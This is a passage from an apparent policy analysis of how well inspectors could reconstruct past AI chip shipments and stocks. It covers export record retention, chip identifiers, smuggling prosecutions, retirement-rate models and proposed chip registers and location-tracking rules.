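| Factory | Batch and test logs | Foundry, packaging plant, chip designer | Company policy | Deletion after the product line closes |
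| Server builder | List of chips in each server, warranty file | Server builder | Company policy | Deletion, or a failed move to new software |
| Distributor | Purchase order, invoice, packing list, end-user certificate | Exporter, distributor, freight company | Five years under US export rules | Lawful disposal, or the company dissolves |
| Data centre | Asset register, repair log, electricity bills | Operator | Company policy and tax law | Sale or closure of the site, staff turnover |
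| Resale | Invoice, perhaps without serial numbers | Broker and buyer | Tax law, where it applies | Resale without paperwork |
| Scrap | Certificate of destruction | Recycler and last owner | Contract or company policy | Deletion, or nobody issued a certificate |

Small distributors' records are probably the least likely to survive. Even if the law requires a distributor to keep its invoices, there may be nobody left to produce them once the company has dissolved. If the company survives, its records can still become hard to interpret when staff leave, for example when only the person who compiled a spreadsheet knew what its abbreviations meant.

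A shipment can also leave evidence at its destination. Chinese research institutes and universities bought restricted Nvidia chips throughout 2025 and 2026, and the purchases are on public record, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026). A purchase notice can show that chips were available in China, but it may not show who exported them or when.

### When exporters may discard their records

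Section 762.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, set out in BIS's *Period of retention*, requires American exporters to keep their records for five years. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists these records, which include export control documents, memoranda, notes and correspondence. The Norwegian institute wrote the same period on the shelves that held its reactor charts.

The retention period starts with the export, any known re-export, transfer within a country, transshipment or diversion, or any other end to the transaction, whichever comes last. Records of a July 2020 shipment that the buyer openly re-exported in July 2022 must therefore be kept until July 2027.

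Similarly, the European Union's Regulation 2021/821 on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, requires exporters to keep records for at least five years from the end of the calendar year of export. The table shows when an exporter could lawfully discard its records if nothing extended the period.

| Date of export | US export rule | EU rule | If a ten-year US rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
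| 1 July 2020 | July 2025 | End of 2025 | July 2030 |
| 1 July 2022 | July 2027 | End of 2027 | July 2032 |
| 1 July 2024 | July 2029 | End of 2029 | July 2034 |

Exporters could therefore have destroyed most records of their 2020 shipments already. Many won't have, because storage is cheap and companies often keep files longer than they have to, but an inspector can't count on that. The first American controls on AI chips for China date from October 2022, so records from that month will begin to reach the five-year retention limit in October 2027.

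Under the rule, a diversion extends the retention period only if it is "known", so the shipments that inspectors would most want to examine may be the ones whose records are destroyed first. Suppose an exporter ships servers in July 2022 and someone secretly diverts them a year later. If the exporter finds out before July 2027, it has to keep the records until July 2028. If it doesn't, it can lawfully destroy them in July 2027.

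If an agency asks about a shipment before the five-year retention period ends, the exporter has to keep the relevant records for longer, according to Shipping Solutions, an export software company. An open investigation can therefore preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost, but only for transactions the agency has already asked about.

A Census Bureau rule, *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, requires everyone involved in a shipment to keep the documents for five years from export. The bureau also keeps the electronic filings itself, and these might survive long after an exporter has deleted its files. The filings show the destination the exporter declared but not where the goods went next. Licence applications would add detail, but before November 2026 exporters did not need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore,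 so most shipments there left no licence file.

BIS chose a five-year retention period for records because that is how long the government has to prosecute. In a 2026 notice, BIS says the period corresponds to the statute of limitations and preserves potential evidence for investigations. The rule was not written for arms control inspectors, who might want the same records after thirty years.

In 2024, Congress doubled the time limit for prosecuting sanctions violations to ten years, and the Treasury's sanctions office extended its record-keeping rule to match from March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC to Extend Required Recordkeeping Timelines in March* (2024). In February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, asked Congress to do the same for export controls, the legal news service Mondaq reports. Members introduced bills to do so in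 the House in April (*H.R. 8202*, 2026) and in the Senate in August (*S. 5380*, 2026).

If one of these bills passes, BIS would probably lengthen its retention period too. If the change came soon enough, it could preserve the records from 2022 and 2024, but not any from 2020 that exporters have already shredded.

### What the chip itself can show

The serial number on a label is the easiest identifier to read but the least reliable, because the label may belong to a different machine. In August 2025, compliance staff from Super Micro Computer, an American server builder, recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's premises, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the staff were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

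An inspector can learn more by switching a server on. Nvidia's data centre chips store a serial number and a second unique identifier electronically, and standard monitoring software displays both. The H100 also contains a secret cryptographic key installed at the factory. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key, which a non-working replica could not do. A certificate from Nvidia then confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip.

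The identifiers can therefore establish that a chip is genuine and what model it is. Manufacturers also commonly print a code on the package that gives the year and week of assembly. That is more precise than many of the dates laboratories obtain for plutonium, but it gives only the earliest possible date for the shipment, because the chip could have spent a year in a warehouse before anyone exported it.

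An identifier is also much less useful without other records. Inspectors who read the number of an H100 in a data centre can trace it to a particular server, an invoice and a first buyer if Nvidia and the server builder still have their lists. Otherwise, they know that the chip is a genuine H100 but not how it got there.

Wear leaves some traces too. Memory cells occasionally return a wrong bit, and the chip corrects most of these errors and counts them. Recent Nvidia chips also record which faulty memory rows they have stopped using. A high error count may suggest long use, but a new chip with poor memory can have more errors than a good one after three years, and temperature also affects the rate. Analysts can calculate neutron fluence from a calcium-41 ratio, but they have no equation for calculating hours of use from an error count. Technicians may also have reset some counters during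 maintenance.

The solid-state drives in a server record how many hours they have been switched on. But operators replace drives when they fail, so a drive with 2,000 hours could be in a server that has run for 20,000.

None of this evidence identifies the chip's past owners. It also doesn't show what the chip computed, because its working memory goes blank when the power goes off. To find that out, an inspector would need the data centre's job logs or customer accounts. Knowing who owned the chip may not help much, since most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI.

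### What investigators have reconstructed

Recent American prosecutions give some idea of how well investigators can trace a shipment after a few years. The table shows how long after the alleged events prosecutors brought charges or, in the Hao Global case, the defendants pleaded guilty.

| Case | Alleged shipments, orders or conspiracy | Charges or pleas | Age of the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | October 2024–May 2025 | October 2025 | 5–12 months |
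| Janford Realtor | September 2023–November 2025 | November 2025 | Up to 26 months |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Orders in October 2023 and April 2024 | March 2026 | 29 and 23 months |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (Super Micro servers) | 2024–2025 | March 2026 | Up to 27 months |
| Lui (Earthmade Computer) | 2023–2024 | September 2026 | About 21–45 months |

Every event in these cases falls within the five-year retention period, so the cases don't show what investigators could do after it ends. Most of the details below are allegations that no court has yet tested.

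The oldest shipments are in the case against Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates them to 2023 and 2024, and prosecutors value the hardware at more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips, costing about $7.6 million, and a packing list for their shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

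Without that email, the other two documents would place the servers in Malaysia. Such an email is also much less likely to survive than an invoice, since people delete messages and change companies. The order is only about 2.5 percent of the alleged total. Bank records cover more of the trade, including over $176 million that Lui's company received in 2024 from two Malaysia-based shipment companies, but payments don't identify individual servers.

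Order records can also lead analysts to overcount shipments. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an order for 750 servers in October 2023, worth about $170 million, and another for 500 in April 2024. The evidence includes signed certificates, emails, text messages and a partial payment of more than $20 million. Neither sale went through. In the first case, the chip maker tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't. If only the order forms and the payment had survived, a later analyst might have counted 1,250 servers that were never shipped.

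The largest case concerns Super Micro's servers. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025. The department states how much was diverted only for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. The total diverted could therefore be anywhere from a fifth of the purchases to nearly all of them.

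Investigators in that case had messages between the defendants and video from a warehouse. Both are easily lost, and surveillance systems often record over old footage within weeks. Investigators may also get a witness, because Willy Sun, one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty in November 2026 and agreed to give information and testify if prosecutors ask, EconoTimes reports. Another defendant, the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third is still at large.

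Even a guilty plea may leave the number of chips uncertain. Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global admitted smuggling, but the figure of at least $160 million in the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* includes attempted exports. In the Janford Realtor case, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* alleges four exports, the first two totaling 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model.

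Taiwanese prosecutors were more exact in August 2026, when they charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China. The B300 is a much newer model, so investigators had fresh evidence.

An inquiry into Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, has taken longer. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The government announced no charges against Megaspeed when it described the investigation in November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The request to Nvidia may also matter because it should require Nvidia to keep those records past the normal limit.

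These cases probably make reconstruction look easier than it is. Prosecutors bring charges when they have good evidence, so shipments that left little trace are less likely to appear in court. Investigators could also search phones and obtain bank records, which an international inspector might not be able to do. But prosecutors only have to prove that a crime took place, so they may have had no reason to trace every chip. An inspection with that goal might find more.

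### Estimates from outside

Researchers without access to company files have to estimate smuggling indirectly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* is a 2025 working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It argues partly from China's long history of acquiring restricted American technology and partly from the advantages of American chips over those that Chinese buyers can get legally. It combines open-source evidence with a probabilistic model to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

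That range is wide because outsiders can observe so little. An investigator who knew the buyers could narrow it quickly, but the paper says detailed data on smuggling are difficult to collect under existing laws. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that American officials think at least 115,000 restricted chips have reached China. This figure has no stated method and doesn't refer to a single year, so it only weakly supports the CNAS median.

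If the CNAS median is close to the truth, prosecutors have given dollar amounts for only a small part of the trade. The amounts in the Super Micro, Lui and Hao Global cases add up to about $970 million. Lui's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, $970 million would buy about 28,000 chips, a fifth of the CNAS median for 2024 alone. This comparison is rough because the cases cover three years, include some failed exports and involve newer chips that may have cost more.

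Estimates of legal sales start from company accounts. For most chips and periods the sellers don't publish exact numbers, so Epoch AI takes the revenue that Nvidia and AMD, a rival designer, report and divides it among different models. In simplified form:

**chips sold = revenue × share of revenue from that model ÷ average price**

If a company earns $10 billion from AI chips in a year, and 80 percent of that comes from one model priced at $30,000, it sold about 267,000 chips of that model. If the share could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent and the price anywhere from $25,000 to $35,000, the estimate ranges from 200,000 to 360,000. Nvidia has narrowed this uncertainty for its two recent chip generations, Hopper and Blackwell, by disclosing more about total sales.

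In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). One newer chip can count as several H100s because the unit measures computing power. Epoch AI divides the total among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports of large purchases. These sources are reasonably good for companies that announce their data centres, but much less so for small buyers that disclose nothing.

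Such totals can't reveal smuggling by subtraction. If CNAS's 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would make up less than 1 percent of the world total of 15 million H100 equivalents, and a 5 percent error in that total would be 750,000. That error would hide the smuggled chips, much as the uncertainty in the invented state's balance could hide 100 kg of plutonium.

The published accounts should at least last. In 2035 an analyst could still use Nvidia's annual reports to estimate how many H100s it sold in 2023, even if exporters had thrown out every packing list showing where the chips went.

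## How fast an estimate of past AI chip stocks would degrade

Even if inspectors know how many AI chips a country received, they still have to work out how many it still has. They can do this the same way as for plutonium, starting with shipments instead of production and subtracting the chips that have failed, gone to a recycler or left the country.

### An illustrative stock model

Suppose a country received 100,000 AI chips in one year, and its data centres have since retired a fixed share of the remaining chips every year. Nobody kept track, and inspectors know only that the share was between 5 and 15 percent. Both rates are invented to show how the error grows. The number of chips left after t years is:

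**chips left = chips shipped × (1 − annual retirement rate)ᵗ**

| Years since shipment | Left at 5% a year | Left at 15% a year | Gap (nearest thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 85,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 85,700 | 61,400 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 77,400 | 44,400 | 33,000 |
| 10 | 59,900 | 19,700 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 35,800 | 3,900 | 32,000 |

The gap peaks at about 40,000 chips after a little over ten years, then shrinks because few chips are left to lose at the higher rate. The estimate still gets worse in relative terms. The higher figure is 1.7 times the lower one after five years, three times after ten and nine times after twenty.

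Chips have no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. For a sense of scale, *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) cites a 54-day stretch in which Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI.) If the 33,000 chips in doubt after five years were H100s, they could supply the same number of chip-hours in about 27 days.

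So far the model assumes that inspectors know exactly how many chips arrived. Suppose instead that sellers' records give the number to within 5 percent for five years, the usual retention period, and that later estimates are accurate only to within 20 percent. The table combines the lowest shipment figure with the higher retirement rate, and the highest with the lower rate, so the results are outer limits. The true number would more probably be somewhere in the middle.

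| Years since shipment | Error in shipments | Fewest chips left | Most chips left | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5% | 80,800 | 99,800 | 19,000 |
| 3 | ±5% | 58,300 | 90,000 | 32,000 |
| 5, records intact | ±5% | 42,200 | 81,200 | 39,000 |
| 5, records gone | ±20% | 35,500 | 92,900 | 57,000 |
| 10 | ±20% | 15,700 | 71,800 | 56,000 |

Losing the sellers' records immediately widens the range by about 18,000 chips. Even ±20 percent may be optimistic if the surviving documents are misleading. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes American licensing records that covered nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the model concerned. An analyst who found only the licences could overcount by hundreds of thousands of chips.

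A state could exploit the uncertainty about retirement. If the true rate was 5 percent, the state would have 77,400 chips after five years. It could show inspectors 44,400 and say the rest had worn out. Without disposal records, the inspectors could not prove that 33,000 chips were missing.

The gap eventually shrinks only because the model covers a single year's shipments. If the country received 100,000 chips every year, it would have between 535,000 and 803,000 just after the tenth delivery, and the gap would still be growing.

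### Failure, retirement and resale in practice

Data from real machines suggest that much less than 15 percent of chips fail each year. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyses two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois. According to Zeoli, Delta's technicians replaced six cards among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The annual replacement rate was 0.36 percent for the A100 and 0.82 percent for the H100.

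The H100 rate corresponds to only two replaced cards, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent. Newer chips may also be less reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as A100s.

A much higher figure that has circulated widely is an annual failure rate of 9 percent, which SpaceDaily reported in December 2025 and attributed to a Meta study of its Llama model. Zeoli traces the number to the 54 days of Llama 3 training, when faulty GPUs caused 148 unplanned stoppages and their memory caused another 72. That is about nine stoppages per hundred chips a year. But this isn't a retirement rate, because Meta was counting interrupted jobs, and most memory errors need only a restart after the chip stops using the faulty row. *Story of Two GPUs* projects that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent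 spare capacity to handle failures, but that isn't a retirement rate either, because chips that are out of service may return to use.

The best evidence over a longer period comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* draws on a survival study of its GPUs. In the best-cooled cages, over 95 percent survived three years. In those same cages, six-year survival was above 90 percent for the GPUs closest to the cold air and above 60 percent for those furthest from it. These six-year figures equate to annual losses of at most 1.7 and 8.2 percent.

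The next table puts these rates into the model, with 100,000 chips and no error in the shipment count.

| Source of the rate | Annual loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | 0.36% | 98,200 | 96,500 |
| Delta, H100 | 0.82% | 96,000 | 92,100 |
| Titan, closest to the cold air | 1.7% | 91,600 | 83,900 |
| Titan, furthest from it | 8.2% | 65,300 | 42,700 |

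After five years the range is 65,300 to 98,200 chips, which is about as wide as the range from the invented rates but much higher. Inspectors could narrow it considerably if they knew how well the data centres had cooled their chips. The table also makes it hard to believe the state's claim that its chips wore out. To have only 44,400 left after five years, it would have to have lost them almost twice as fast as the worst-cooled group.

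The state could instead say that its operators had scrapped or sold working chips. Operators retire chips that still work, usually a whole model at a time. Zeoli reports that Google and Microsoft retired the K80, an Nvidia chip from 2014, from their clouds after about seven years. Microsoft retired the V100 at eight years, and Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, at nine years by Zeoli's count. But Goedecke notes that Amazon's cloud division claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server.

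A fixed annual rate describes this behaviour poorly. Suppose 1 percent of the 100,000 chips fail each year and the operators replace the whole fleet between the sixth and ninth years. In year seven, the data centres have either about 93,000 of the chips or none. If they have none, those 93,000 could still be working elsewhere, because cloud companies don't necessarily destroy the chips they retire.

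Nobody seems to publish figures for how many used AI chips change hands, so the model has no measured resale rate. This is a serious gap because few chips fail, and the uncertainty about a country's stock therefore depends mostly on what owners did with working chips. An inspector needs invoices and certificates of destruction to establish that.

### How chips differ from plutonium

If 15 percent of the remaining chips fail each year, half are gone in a little over four years. At 5 percent, that takes about thirteen and a half years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the invented state's 5,000 kg would shrink by only about 7 kg in fifty years. If the state hid 100 kg in 1975, almost all of it would still exist, and the doubt about it would remain until someone resolved it. Doubt about a single shipment of chips mostly disappears as the chips fail, though this takes decades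 at the lower rate.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but their role is closer to a reactor's because they are the equipment that makes the product, a trained model. Anyone with access to the model can copy it onto a few drives, and it will still work after all the chips that trained it have been recycled.

Computation leaves no residue comparable to reactor graphite or reprocessing waste. Electricity bills might show that a data centre was busy, but not whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the days they ran could calculate an upper limit on the computing done, much as an analyst multiplies a reactor's power by its operating time. The inspector would still not know which models the state had trained or how many copies existed.

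Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed creating the missing evidence by having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep enough information about each training run for inspectors to check the snapshots against it. Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. The snapshots could not cover anything a chip had computed before it began saving them.

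### Chip registers and baseline counts

A register of each chip's serial number, owner and location would stop the error from growing if owners had to report every sale and prove every disposal. Suppose inspectors count 80,000 of the 100,000 chips after three years. Two years later, they should find 80,000 minus any certified disposals. If nobody records disposals, the model's two rates give a range of 57,800 to 72,200.

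The first count does not prove that the country showed inspectors all its chips. After three years, with sellers' records intact, the country could have had up to 90,000 chips, so up to 10,000 might be hidden. If inspectors first arrived after ten years and counted 20,000, as many as 52,000 others could exist.

Several proposals from 2025 include a register, but they would treat existing chips differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes requiring chip owners and data centre operators to register their chips and the chips' locations, and to update the register when chips are sold. This would cover chips already sold, because the duty falls on whoever holds them now. But it relies on owners to come forward, and those with smuggled chips have a strong reason not to.

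*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that each state-of-the-art chip have a unique identifier and that producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. A chip sold before reporting began would enter this register only when somebody resold it. Nvidia's data centre chips already store a unique identifier, so that requirement need not be an obstacle.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register in which chip makers would report their output and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs papers and large users' purchase data. The register would mainly cover new production. Companies could add their earlier sales, but inspectors could check those only against whatever paperwork had survived the usual five-year retention period.

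The strictest scheme is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Governments would have 120 days to locate, list and consolidate their larger groups of chips, including those bought years earlier, and would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the treaty's inspectors certified their destruction.

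Under that last rule, a state could no longer explain a missing chip by saying it had worn out. But the rule helps only with chips on the first list. An honest state that had scrapped half its chips before the treaty would have no certificates for them, and inspectors might suspect it of hiding those chips. A government that expects such a treaty could protect itself by having its recyclers record serial numbers now.

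### American location rules in late 2026

The United States is close to requiring some tracking by law. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. The Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

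Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the measure in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

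In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the act, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), that gives a good idea of how it would work, although the final text may differ. Within a year, Commerce would have to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be an on-site inventory, a regular statement by a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for, or software that estimates a chip's location. Commerce could not use the act to require changes to the hardware or to regulate chips inside the United States.

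The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A server that reached Malaysia in 2023 and has stayed with the same owner therefore seems to fall outside it. A sale in 2028 could bring the server under the requirement, but a smuggler would be unlikely to report the sale.

Huizenga's text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to record each covered chip's location and current user. This record would be the closest thing to a chip register in American law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that it should be mandatory because it could help inspectors verify a future treaty. The argument is sound, because without the record Commerce might learn that a chip had not gone to China but keep no lasting account of where it was.

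On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, before the law required it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs by Nvidia's count, but that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement. The world's stock of AI chips was already above 15 million H100 equivalents in January, so the software probably covers a few percent of it at most.

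The software works with some chips already sold. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists it as compatible with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but does not list the A100. Only the two newer generations can cryptographically prove that a report comes from a genuine chip, so inspectors would have less reason to trust readings from an H100.

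Location software of the kind the act describes measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but perhaps not a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

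| Scheme | Main information recorded | Does it cover chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' register | Current owner and place | Yes, if owners report them |
| Sellers' register | Each transfer, by unique identifier | Only when someone resells them |
| Factory register | Output and sales | Only if companies add old sales |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Larger groups of chips, wherever they came from | Yes, if the state declares them or inspectors find them |
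| Chip Security Act (June 2026 version) | Evidence of diversion; location and user if Commerce chooses | Apparently only if they change hands or country again |
| Fleet Intelligence | Identity and location | Hopper and later, if the operator installs it |

### Do old chips still matter?

The value of tracing chips from 2023 depends partly on how long they remain useful for training the largest models. For five chip designs since the V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. Even at the 15 percent rate, half of the modeled chips would still exist at that point.

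Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), by the technology policy lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, argued that a data centre with limited power earns more by replacing its old chips, because newer ones do more work per watt. Kshirsagar doubted that there were enough buyers for the used chips, and noted that H100 rental prices had fallen from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025.

Rental prices have since risen. By August 2026 the H100 rented for close to $3 an hour, according to the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), which uses the same data provider. The article suggests that more efficient AI models may be keeping old chips in demand by doing more with the same hardware. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging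 AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* says the cloud company CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts into 2029. Chips that customers will pay for in their ninth year are clearly still useful, although a shortage of new chips may explain part of the demand.

How much a missing old chip matters depends on what an agreement is meant to limit. If governments worry about falling behind the leading developers, they should compare it with the newest chips. If each year's new chips do 50 percent more work than the previous year's, the model's gap is equivalent to 8,000 new chips after two years, 4,300 after five and 700 after ten. By this measure, the uncertainty is greatest early on and mostly gone after a decade.

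If an agreement instead capped the total computing that anyone could use for training, or stopped the production of new chips, this discount would no longer apply. The 33,000 chips in doubt after five years could do as much work as when they were new, and a state could pool them for a single training run. A secret site would be easier to spot if it used old chips, because they use more power for the same work. Goedecke roughly estimates that an A100 needs two and a half times as much electricity as a B100, which is two generations newer.
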